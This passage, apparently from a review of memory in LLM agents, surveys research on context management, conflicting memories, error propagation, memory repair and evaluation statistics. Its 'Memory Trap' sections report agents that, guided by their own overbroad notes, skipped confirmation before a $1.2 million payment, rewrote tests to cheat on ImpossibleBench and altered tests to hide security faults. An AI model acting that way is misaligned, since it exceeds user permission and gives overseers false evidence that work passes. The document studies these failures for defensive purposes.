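There is little evidence that the combined score beats simpler rules. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the score to decide which parts of a coding agent's running history to keep. On the eight tasks that finished under every method, the agent made 0.375 fewer repeated tool calls per task with the score than when the program dropped the oldest text first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The importance ratings required 285 extra model calls, and runs took 67 seconds longer on average. The study was too small to rule out a benefit, and it did not measure whether the agent fixed the code.

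### Letting the agent search

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, gave the choice to the agent. Their design imitates an operating system, which moves data between a computer's small working memory and its disk. The context holds fixed instructions, a block of notes that the agent can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the context, one database stores every message and another stores longer texts that the agent decides to keep. Text moves between them as follows:

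1. When the context is about 70% full, the program inserts a warning. The agent can then save anything important from the queue to its notes or to the second database.
2. When the context is full, the program removes the older messages from the queue and folds them into a running summary.
3. The removed messages stay in the database. If the agent issues a search command, the program adds the results to the queue, a page at a time.

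In a test with questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 92.5% correctly with MemGPT, which searches the original text, and 32.1% with only a summary. Searching was clearly better than relying on a summary, but the test did not compare it with giving GPT-4 the full history. That history would probably have fit in GPT-4's context, since it consisted of five sessions of about a dozen messages each, and Packer and colleagues estimated that the context could hold about 140 messages.

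An agent that decides for itself when to search also has to realize that there is something to find. If the summary omits a customer's request to exchange a lamp, the request is still in the database, but the context may contain nothing that prompts the agent to look for it.

### Reminding the agent of what it has already seen

An agent can also fail to act on information that is still in its context. It may read a requirement and later violate it while fixing something else, or retry a command that it has already seen fail. Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta call this *behavioral state decay* in *Remember When It Matters* (2026). They added a second model, the *memory agent*, to watch the agent doing the task.

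At each step, the memory agent receives the task description, the last eight messages and its memory bank. It first updates the bank, which holds facts about the task, a record of what the other agent has tried, and private notes on progress. It then either writes a short reminder for the next step or does nothing. In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, but the database listed a regular member. Without the memory agent, the agent handling the case paid compensation based on the customer's claim. It relied on verified records when the memory agent reminded it to.

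With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of 8.3 points, or seven tasks out of 85. On 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, its score rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 also performed the tasks, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. Sonnet's larger gains may therefore come partly from having a stronger model review its work.

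A comparison on τ²-Bench supports that reading.

| What the memory agent did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% |
| Kept a bank and chose when to give a reminder | 61.2% |
| Kept a bank and gave a reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Gave reminders without keeping a bank | 60.8% |
| Kept a bank and showed all of it at every step | 58.6% |

The reminders worked almost as well without any bank, scoring 0.4 points lower, a difference of about one task. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that weights the three service domains equally, on which the full design leads by 0.8 to 3.3 points. On the task-weighted figures, showing the whole bank helped less than reminders, which suggests that an agent benefits from having the relevant item picked out for it. Serval's repeated line giving the correct count similarly picked out a single number. The memory agent is expensive because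 it adds calls to a leading model at every step.

### When stored memories conflict

A memory bank often holds several entries on the same subject that can't all apply. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three such situations with simulated users. In the first, a fact has changed, as when a customer moves house. In the second, a later remark wrongly contradicts a stable fact, and the system should keep the original. In the third, two preferences are both valid under different conditions, as when a customer wants small refunds on a gift card and large ones on PayPal.

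The experiment tested six memory systems on the histories of 12 users. Each history was about 204,000 tokens long and contained deliberately added, similar facts about other people. For three of the systems, the table gives the share of questions answered correctly and, in brackets, the share for which the right memory was among the top three results.

| System | Changed fact | False contradiction | Conditional preference |
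|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% (55%) | 44% (57%) | 84% (89%) |
| LangMem | 50% (78%) | 19% (32%) | 16% (20%) |
| Mem0 | 12% (20%) | 19% (29%) | 77% (82%) |

MemOS had the highest average score, 55%, but no system did well at everything. LangMem handled changed facts best and conditional preferences worst, perhaps because a system built to replace old facts with new ones tends to lose the conditions attached to them.

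Most wrong answers came from failing to retrieve the right memory, but when LangMem made errors on changed facts, it had usually retrieved the right memory. Retrieving five entries instead of three helped some systems find the right memory but often left it low in the list. Removing similar facts about other people improved every system, which fits the lamp example, where a close match displaced the useful entry.

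### Memories that are right but don't apply

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) tests cases where retrieval works but the memory still does harm. Each of its 1,050 cases has a conversation that establishes a habit, followed by a question that requires something else. In one, the model has solved several puzzles by combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. It then gets the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, which need a factorial (4! = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found the factorial without the earlier conversation, but kept trying basic arithmetic when the conversation was included. In another case, an earlier task required a strict XML format, and the model wrapped a single number in the full template when the user wanted only the number.

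All five ways of supplying the history lowered the average score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.2 without memory, 71.2 with the best memory system and 60.7 with the full history. Qwen3-30B scored 81.8 without memory and at most 71.0 with it. Every question can be answered without the history, so these scores measure the harm memory can do, not its benefits. One group of cases uses deliberately false safety information, which is a different problem from applying a true memory where it isn't relevant.

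The misleading habit in the history lowered the score, not the added length. On a set of cases where the task changes, the model scored 92.3 with no history, 94.4 with a history from which the researchers had removed the habit, and 31.1 with the habit left in. A quarter of the misleading history was enough to lower the score to 36.0.

Agents also follow memories that are wrong for the task. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents plausible but wrong advice on 77 WebArena tasks. Five models of very different ability followed it on their first step in 63% to 72% of cases. When they followed it, their success rates were between 17% and 31%, so the better models lost more. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 49% to 24%, while the weakest model lost only two points. Chen and colleagues had chosen tasks whose outcomes were sensitive to memory, which probably inflates the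 losses. But they found the same pattern on 231 tasks of their own (a separate benchmark, also called MemTrapBench), where wrong advice lowered success rates by 10 to 26 points and correct advice raised them by 25 to 31.

### The memory trap

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the memories or scripted the whole history. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested notes that agents wrote for themselves after ordinary, harmless sessions. The user makes a reasonable request, and the agent later applies it where the user never meant it to apply. This differs from memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants the harmful entry.

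The error can happen when the agent writes the note or when it reads it. Let H be the earlier session and m the memory it left. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson of that session is justified, sc(m) the situations that the memory's wording covers, and sc_π(m) the situations in which the agent π acts on it. The agent has overgeneralized in writing if the wording covers too much:

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

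Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation x outside sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent is following a note that is too broad. Otherwise, the agent overgeneralized when reading the note. A raw transcript covers exactly what happened, so any such error with a transcript comes from how the agent read it.

Two notes show the difference. Suppose acting without confirmation is fine in one context, c₀, such as deleting scratch files, and harmful everywhere else. The agent could write either of these:

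m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

The first note (m_full) keeps the context that the second (m_gist) omits. An agent that follows its notes exactly never does harm with m_full, but with m_gist it does harm whenever a task falls outside c₀, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀). If one in five later tasks involves something other than scratch files, that rate is 20%. Consolidation can lose conditions in the same way, but here a single session is enough to lose them.

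Liang and colleagues ran each experiment in two parts. An agent first completed a harmless task and wrote a note about it. The same model then started a fresh session with no memory, its note, or the raw transcript of the first task, and was given a new task outside the scope of the first. The right action in the second task did not depend on the memory, so they could attribute any increase in harmful behavior to overgeneralization.

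### Skipped checks, harsh reviews and rewritten tests

The first experiment concerned autonomy. Agents carried out small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and when they asked for confirmation, the user told them not to ask. The later tasks were simulated and included payments, medical visits and access controls. A model judge rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

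Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an unsafe action in less than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the group of tasks. After one chore, Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In all ten runs with this note, it sent a batch of payments totaling about $1.2 million to an unverified account, whereas it raised the problem first in all ten runs without the note. The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run themselves, although the user had only asked them to stop asking questions.

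The second experiment tested feedback on a user's work. Some users had asked for rigor after vague praise had let their mistakes through. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event had the opposite effect, with Sonnet 4.6 preferring the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. The test of sound arguments used only 40 of them and ten notes per model, but the increase is far too large to be noise.

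In the third experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests. The code was correct, so changing the tests was right. The agents then worked on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, it rose only from 18% to 19%.

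Part of Fable 5's result may depend on the study's decision to count runs that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's from 60% to 95%. Memory also changed how many runs finished, so neither these rates nor the rates across all runs isolate its effect on cheating.

The same notes could lead the agent to hide security faults. In 50 further cases, the test was correct, but the code was broken and the agent could not edit it. In 77% of runs with its notes, Opus 4.7 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 12% of runs without memory. In one case, the rewritten test asserted that a user with an unknown role should be able to delete data.

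### Transcripts against notes

In most of these tests, raw transcripts did less harm than notes. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent took an unsafe action, across 100 everyday tasks where it should have asked the user first.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
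| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 3% | 5% |

The gap was wider still in the tests with broken code, where Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of runs with notes and 1% with transcripts. This adds to the case for keeping raw records. But when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of runs whether it had notes or transcripts. Liang and colleagues don't know why batches have this effect.

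A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. The results suggest that writing narrower notes would not be enough to prevent unsafe actions. Notes that the judge rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Yet when GPT-5.6 had its own notes from test repairs, it hid a fault in 96% of runs, up from 36%. A reviewer who finds an agent's notes reasonable therefore can't conclude that the agent will apply them reasonably.

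These tasks were all designed to fall outside the memory's scope, so the rates do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The memory was also always in the context, whereas a deployed agent that searches its memory might not retrieve a note about scratch files during a payment task. If the note were in a file that loads in every session, it would still be in the context.

### Limiting the harm

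A stricter search does not reliably fix the problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the relevance threshold for loading a memory, results on 684 WebArena tasks got slightly worse for both models they tested. The lamp record is highly relevant, so it would pass any such threshold.

Warning the agent works better, but it can also make correct memories less useful. A prefix that told Qwen3.5-27B to verify a memory before acting on it reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17 points and the benefit of correct advice by 11. Wang and colleagues wrote a longer prompt, AdaptiveMem, that describes four risks and tells the model to answer normally when none of them arises. On a sample of 200 MemTrapBench cases, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores by 11 to 15 points and Qwen3-30B's by 3 to 4, without lowering either model's score on a standard memory test. The benchmark also has four kinds of trap,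 and the prompt seems to have been written with them in mind, so it may help less with other kinds.

Another option is to leave memory out until the agent needs it. Chen and colleagues had agents try each task without memory and loaded correct advice only after a failure. On WebArena, Qwen3.5-27B completed 51% of tasks this way, against 42% when the advice was always present and 40% with no memory. The method gives the agent a second attempt, but retrying without memory added only 2 to 3 points. It requires a reliable signal of failure and a task the agent can safely repeat. The returns agent could use it when the shop's system rejects a refund, but not when a refund goes through to the wrong account.

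For actions that can't be undone, Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission alongside each memory, and having the program ask the user before acting on a remembered preference. They also suggest training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence, not instructions, when the stakes are high. They haven't tested any of these proposals. The confirmation step looks the most promising for the returns agent, because ordinary code could require it for every refund above a certain amount, regardless of what the agent's notes contain or how it interprets them.

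## Tracing and repairing an error already in memory

Suppose the returns agent tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 14 days, when the real limit is 30. Someone who notices the mistake can correct that reply, but by then the wrong limit may also be in a note in the agent's memory, in other notes that a model wrote from that note, and in the customer's plans. To repair the error, the program has to find these copies and change them without losing correct information in the memory.

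### Two routes into later turns

The program may write the wrong answer to memory, so that the model reads "return limit: 14 days" the next time the subject comes up. A customer who believes the limit is 14 days may also ask for an extension. Even if its memory is correct, the model can accept the premise and explain how to apply for one.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these routes by continuing each conversation in four ways. At one turn, they prepared two versions of the model's answer, one correct and one with a single fact wrong. In each continuation, they gave one version to the part of the program that updates the memory and the same or the other version to a model playing the user. In the labels below, the first letter shows which version went into memory and the second shows which version the user saw (c for correct, e for error). The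 percentages are invented.

| Trajectory | Memory update | User's next question | Later replies containing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | Correct answer | Correct answer | 2% |
| ec | Wrong answer | Correct answer | 42% |
| ce | Correct answer | Wrong answer | 12% |
| ee | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | 47% |

If Y is the share of replies that contain the error, the effects are

total effect = Y(ee) − Y(cc) = 47 − 2 = 45 points

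memory effect = Y(ec) − Y(cc) = 42 − 2 = 40 points

question effect = Y(ce) − Y(cc) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

interaction = total − memory − question = 45 − 40 − 10 = −5 points

Subtracting Y(cc) removes the mistakes the model would have made anyway. The interaction is negative here because some replies would have gone wrong by either route alone, and each of these still counts as only one error when both routes are present.

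Each conversation continues freely after the first turn, so an error that entered through the customer's question can be in memory one turn later. The effects therefore show where the error entered, but not every path it took afterward.

### How long the error lasted

Xiao and colleagues built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, on topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines, and put the error in turn 3. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo3, gave the answers. A larger Qwen model played the user and judged whether each reply contained the error. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the wrong answer entered memory, 125 for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo3, so the results show what happens to an error once it is in memory, not how often errors get there.

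One turn after the error, the total effect on Qwen2.5's ordinary replies was 0.584, meaning the error appeared 58 percentage points more often than in the clean conversations. By the twelfth turn, the effect had fallen to 0.040. For OLMo3, it fell from 0.642 to 0.067.

Some of this fall may have occurred only because the conversation had moved on, so the researchers also asked about the fact directly. One turn after the error, the effect on answers to the direct question was 0.944 for Qwen2.5 and 0.767 for OLMo3. Direct questions could still bring out the error after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. An operator who reads only the agent's normal conversations could easily conclude too early that an error is gone.

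The memory route affected answers to direct questions more than the question route did, and the question route depended more on whether the user came back to the subject. Wrong preferences lasted longest in Qwen2.5, while wrong plans lasted longest in OLMo3. In both models, wrong plans substantially changed what the user asked later. When another model, GLM-5.2, judged all 35,280 outcomes again, it found fewer errors but the same overall pattern.

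### Rewritten memory and separate entries

In those conversations, the memory was a single text that a model rewrote after every turn, in the style of MemoryBank. Xiao and colleagues also tried a memory that stores each exchange as a separate entry and retrieves the three entries sharing the most words with the current question. The error steadily faded from the rewritten text but stayed in the separate entries, because the second design never revises an entry.

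This result shows a risk of keeping raw records. They preserve mistakes along with facts, so the program needs a way to correct or withdraw an entry. But the result doesn't show that rewriting makes a better memory. The comparison measured whether the error was still in memory, not how often it led to a wrong answer, and an entry can only do harm on a turn when the program retrieves it. Rewriting can also remove an error by dropping the whole subject, including whatever was correct. In the puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raw records worked far better than constantly rewritten lessons.

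Some repairs also require raw records. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, led models to a wrong conclusion and then compressed the conversation into a short note. In one case, a customer bought 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, but the model accepted a wrong price for the pens and got a total of $55. One version of the note kept the total, and another used the same space for the quantities and prices. Kwon then told the model which step was wrong without giving the right figure. A model with the quantities and prices could work out that the total was $46, but a model with only the old total had nothing to calculate from, and stronger models did no better than weak ones in that case.

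Four of Kwon's eight models confidently repeated the old value, although they declined to answer when their memory was empty. The other four declined in both cases until Kwon made them fill in a form with no option to abstain. They then entered the old value 72% to 100% of the time, but never with an empty memory. Many tools that agents use have required fields of this kind, so a note that keeps a wrong conclusion without its source can be worse than no note.

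### Repairing the conversation, the memory or both

Xiao and colleagues next tried to undo the damage in the Qwen2.5 conversations that used the rewritten memory. Just before the third turn after the error, they restored the dialogue, the memory or both. They then asked direct questions on the remaining turns and measured the remaining effect as the average difference between these answers and those from a clean conversation.

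| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| Dialogue | 0.129 | (0.178 − 0.129) / 0.178 = 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | (0.178 − 0.053) / 0.178 = 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | (0.178 − 0.003) / 0.178 = 98.3% |

The reductions from the two single repairs add up to 97.7%, almost the same as the reduction from the joint repair, so the two seem to have removed largely separate parts of the error's influence. Correcting the memory alone left about 30% of the effect because the model could still read the old exchange and the user was still working from it.

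The 98.3% result is unsurprising because restoring both parts puts the conversation roughly where it would have been without the error. The operator of a real agent has no clean copy to restore and must first find out what the right entry would have been. The experiment also covered only one model and one delay.

### Errors in a summary rewritten at every step

Rewriting memory does not always remove an error, even when the agent can see evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep a running summary. It defines *self-consistency bias* as the persistence of incorrect claims already in the incoming memory. The same false claim passes from one summary to the next, unlike in self-conditioning, which produces new errors. The summaries agree with one another because each partly copies the last.

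In one ScienceWorld-style example, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed the agent in the kitchen and the pot empty. The new summary corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim remained through several more updates, despite repeated observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. The summary later got the room wrong again.

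The study's only evidence on persisting claims is this one trajectory, which the researchers picked out afterward. It shows that the bias can occur, but not how often.

The rest of the study is about training. Choi and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate good demonstrations and added four further objectives, separately and together. They applied each one to the model's internal representation of the summary it was learning to write:

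- *Reward Preservation* trains the model to predict a label for the action, such as whether it completed a subtask.
- *Predictive Preservation* trains it to predict the next observation and summary.
- *Semantic Anchoring* pulls the representation toward the meaning of a reference summary.
- *Update Stability* penalizes the model if a small change to the old summary has a disproportionate effect on the new one.

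The table shows results on tasks that were not in the training data. ScienceWorld gives an average score and ALFWorld a success rate.

| Training | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45.2 | 92.5% |
| With Reward Preservation | 49.0 | 95.5% |
| With Predictive Preservation | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| With Semantic Anchoring | 40.9 | 90.3% |
| With Update Stability | 48.6 | 94.8% |
| With all four | 47.7 | 91.8% |

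Reward Preservation also did best after a further stage of reinforcement learning. In the table, its lead over plain imitation on ALFWorld is four tasks out of 134. The same trained model wrote the summaries and chose the actions, so a better score may reflect better decisions rather than better memory. The researchers did not measure whether any of the objectives reduced self-consistency bias.

Such a measurement would have to count correct claims as well as wrong ones. Suppose a summary contains eight true claims and two false ones. Erasing everything removes both errors, and so scores perfectly on error persistence, but also loses the eight true claims. An update that keeps all eight and one of the errors would usually be far more useful.

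In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, each of which then ended in a wrong answer. Clearing the agent's whole memory removed every faulty entry, but the agent then gave the right answer in only 40.7% of cases.

### Finding where an error began

A targeted repair has to start at the step that introduced the error. Suppose the program correctly stored the 30-day limit, but a later update replaced it with the 14-day limit for sale items. The search then found the entry, and the model quoted it accurately. Rewriting the instructions for answering would not fix the mistake, because the update introduced it.

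Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) turn this into a definition in *MemTrace*. They record every operation of a memory system, with its inputs and outputs, as a graph. The *earliest decisive faulty operation* is the first one that went wrong although everything before it was right. Correcting it must also be enough to produce the right answer, assuming all later operations work properly. In the example, it is the update.

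Researchers collected failures from four memory systems and labeled 160 by hand. A model then had to find the faulty operation in each. GPT-5.4 found it in 18.8% of cases when it read the log as one long text, 38.1% when it followed the graph from the relevant messages, and 46.3% when it searched the operations by keyword. Following the graph worked better for Mem0, whose errors often begin when the system writes or updates an entry, while keyword search tended to jump to the late steps. Even with the best method, the model missed more than half of the faults, although it had the correct answer to work from.

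An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues had a model rewrite only the instructions used in the operations that MemTrace had identified as sources of error. After three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without the diagnosis, the same kind of rewriting lowered it to 44.73%.

A deployed agent doesn't know the correct answer, or even that its answer was wrong. In *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the model that built the memory checks it backward from the answer. The model lists the facts needed to answer the question and looks for each one in the entries it retrieved, then in entries that the search ranked too low, and then in earlier versions. If a fact is in none of them, the error was made when the entry was first written, and the model rewrites the entry from the original conversation. It may attribute the error to a step only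 if it can point to evidence in memory. This method needs old versions of entries, which many memory systems don't keep. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), most agents can only add to their memory or overwrite it, so a faulty update is hard to inspect or undo.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the source of failures by replacing each stage's output with a correct one and checking whether the answer became correct. They could trace 394 of one system's 467 failures. Of those, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. They also planted errors in memory that produced 267 wrong answers. Correcting only the planted error fixed 209 of them, and almost all the rest were due to chance or side effects of rerunning the conversation.

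### Correcting the decisive turn or a later one

Agents that act can also go wrong at one decisive step, which makes the timing of the correction matter. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, where a program can compute the shortest route to the goal from any state. The paper calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it makes that route longer or the task impossible. Across three Qwen3 models, 155 of 262 failed runs (59%) contained a pivotal mistake, and the first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30.

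They replayed 72 of Qwen3-8B's failures from the first pivotal mistake and intervened in different ways.

| Intervention | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Let the model choose again at the decisive turn | 6.9% |
| Force the best action at one random later turn | 17.2% |
| Force the best action at the decisive turn | 59.0% |
| Keep the mistake, and force the best action at the next two turns | 58.3% |

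Correcting the decisive turn worked much better than correcting a random later one. Correcting the two turns right after the mistake worked just as well, so an agent doesn't have to return to the decisive turn if the correction comes immediately. However, this later correction forced two actions instead of one, and most mistakes in a simulated kitchen are easy to reverse. Letting the model choose again didn't help because it gave the mistaken action a median probability of 0.999.

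The agents saw only the last five turns of their history, so the mistake soon left their context, but its effects on the kitchen remained. The models wasted an average of 18 to 21 more turns without recovering.

He and colleagues used this result to train models. A teacher model provides a better action at each apparent pivotal mistake and a recovery action for the next turn or two, and the student learns from both. The trained Qwen3-8B recovered from the 72 mistakes about nine times as often as the original. Ordinary training of a similar kind, without the recovery actions, had reduced failures after a pivotal mistake only from 51% of tasks to 49%.

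### A repair procedure

When someone discovers that the returns agent has been quoting a 14-day limit, the operator can repair the memory in four steps.

The operator traces the wrong reply back through the retrieved entry and its earlier versions to the conversation or document behind it. If an update introduced the error, restoring the previous version may be enough. If the agent misread a source document, such as a shop's policy, when it first wrote the entry, a model should rewrite the entry from that document.

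**Repair includes finding what the agent derived from the error.** Other entries may depend on the wrong limit, such as a note that a certain customer is too late to return a coat. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which correcting a fact but leaving an outdated conclusion in memory gave 90.7% accuracy on later questions. Removing the conclusion as well raised accuracy to 99.6%. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six existing systems, in which between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use after someone had deleted or corrected their source or changed a tool they relied on.

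An entry derived from an error can still be correct. Suppose the shop pays for return shipping when an item is faulty or the customer is a member, and the agent has recorded both. If it then learns that the item was not faulty, the conclusion still holds. In the tests by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the derived conclusions needed repair. A model that recorded which facts supported each conclusion captured about half of the dependencies in the longest chains, but its records still led to 95% to 100% of the wrong conclusions. A random selection of the same number of dependencies led to about two thirds. However, asking a model to record the support took far more computation than it saved, so it may be more efficient to have ordinary code log which entries were in the context and a model recheck everything downstream of the error.

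Zhao and colleagues recommend first withdrawing all the affected entries, so that the agent can't use them during the repair, and restoring each one only after rebuilding and checking it. The results of Xiao and colleagues show that the current conversation needs correcting too. If the agent has already refused a customer's return, the operator also has to contact the customer, because editing the history would only make it contradict what happened. The records of those refusals should stay out of any future lesson-writing, or a model may derive the 14-day rule from them again (error reproduction).

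A correct answer after the repair does not prove that the repair will last. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by rerunning the user's last request with the repaired memory in the 150 cases where the faulty memories had already been identified for the program. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all cases that were answered correctly both times.

| Repair | Right after repair | Failed when rerun | Model calls | Right both times |
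|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Let a model decide what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Trace dependencies, redo affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Trace dependencies, redo every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

The failure rates in the third column cover only the cases that the repair initially fixed. The targeted repair looked best at first, but it did worse than the model's own judgment when the request was repeated. Most of its later failures involved outdated memories, where 78.1% of the repairs failed on the second run.

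The operator should therefore open a fresh session with the repaired memory and ask, in several wordings, how long a customer has to return a coat. Asking about a few facts that the repair should not have changed, such as where refunds go, would show whether it also removed something correct.

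## Testing whether memory helps

Suppose the shop tests its returns agent on 50 cases. The agent handles 30 correctly without memory and 33 with it. The three extra successes could come from the memory, luck or another difference between the runs. The totals also don't show whether the agent repeated old mistakes.

### A test procedure

A fair test takes seven steps, each of which rules out a different false conclusion.

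1. Fix the task sequence in advance, and separate the tasks that build the memory from those that test it. The earlier tasks must not contain the test answers, or an agent that has merely stored those answers will seem to have learned from experience.
2. Run a no-memory baseline with the same model and program. A comparison with an older published score could credit memory with improvements in the model.
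3. Run the agent with the raw records of the earlier tasks. If it does as well with them as with written lessons, the lessons added nothing to its accuracy.
4. Freeze the memory before the test. An agent that keeps writing can learn from feedback on the test cases, and the evaluator may mistake that for the value of what it had already stored.
5. Rebuild the memory from the same tasks in several random orders. Otherwise a gain that depends on one lucky order will look general.
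6. Repeat the whole experiment, including the building of the memory. Repeated tests of one stored memory miss the luck that went into writing it.
7. Report accuracy, agreement between runs and the survival of known errors separately. For the last of these, the evaluator can plant a few wrong entries and count how often they affect the agent's actions. High agreement alone may mean that the agent makes the same mistake every time, and good average accuracy can hide an error that never goes away.

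### How many tasks a test needs

If an agent succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks, the margin of error for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136

The true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere within about 14 points of 60%. When two versions of the agent each handle a separate set of 50 tasks, their variances add, so the margin for the difference is larger:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.192

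That is about 19 points, more than most of the effects of memory that researchers report.

Giving both versions the same tasks narrows the margin. Suppose the shop's 50 cases turned out like this:

| | Right without memory | Wrong without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right with memory | 27 | 6 |
| Wrong with memory | 3 | 14 |

Only nine cases changed. With b cases gained, c lost and n in total,

difference = (b − c) / n = 3 / 50 = 6 points

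margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.96 × √8.82 / 50 = 12 points

Pairing runs both versions on the same cases, which removes the variation in difficulty that they share. If their results were unrelated, the two versions would differ on about 47% of cases instead of 18%, and the margin of error would again be 19 points. Even with pairing, the interval runs from −6 to +18 points, so the shop can't tell whether memory helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point gain, it would need about 380 paired cases, or about 1,000 cases per version without pairing.

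Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out the agent's randomness. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task under two settings, so a task that improves from one success to two counts as progress. But small effects take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs to detect and a 1-point gain about 36. Many studies still report a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

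### Gains and losses in a coding agent

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *MemDev-Bench*. They paired each of 344 SWE-bench Verified problems with earlier tasks from the same software project. A coding agent worked through the earlier tasks in order while one of five memory systems stored its experience. The researchers then froze the memory and ran the agent three times on the SWE-bench problem.

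Testing memory first required stopping the agent from looking up the answers. With open web access, it solved 93% of the problems without any memory, because the real fixes are public. With those sources blocked, it solved 73%.

The researchers used three no-memory runs to divide the problems into 133 that the agent usually failed and 211 that it usually solved, and drew a sample of 50 from the second group. They then ran a new no-memory baseline on both groups. The agent had solved each of the 133 harder problems at most once in the first three runs, but it solved 35.3% of them in the new runs. Comparing the memory results with the old runs would therefore have shown an improvement that memory had not caused.

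The table averages the five memory systems. "Gained" and "lost" are measured against the new baseline.

| History in memory | Harder problems solved | Gained | Lost | Easier problems solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | – | – | 94.0% | – | – |
| Related tasks only | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |

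When the results were weighted to represent all 344 problems, memory added about 2 points if the history contained only related tasks and 1 point if it also contained unrelated ones. The researchers read failures on problems that the agent always solved without memory and found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program.

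Raw trajectories raised success on the harder problems to between 37% and 40%, about as much as the memory systems did. With raw trajectories, the agent took about a third fewer steps but read two and a half to five times as much text. Turning the history into notes therefore reduced the amount of text the agent read but did not clearly improve accuracy. Each set of three runs shared one stored memory, so these results don't include the random variation from building it.

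### Gains that appear without any change

Some of those gains and losses would probably appear between two runs without memory. The coin-toss agent, which succeeds on each task with probability 0.6, would gain 24% of tasks and lose another 24% between two such runs.

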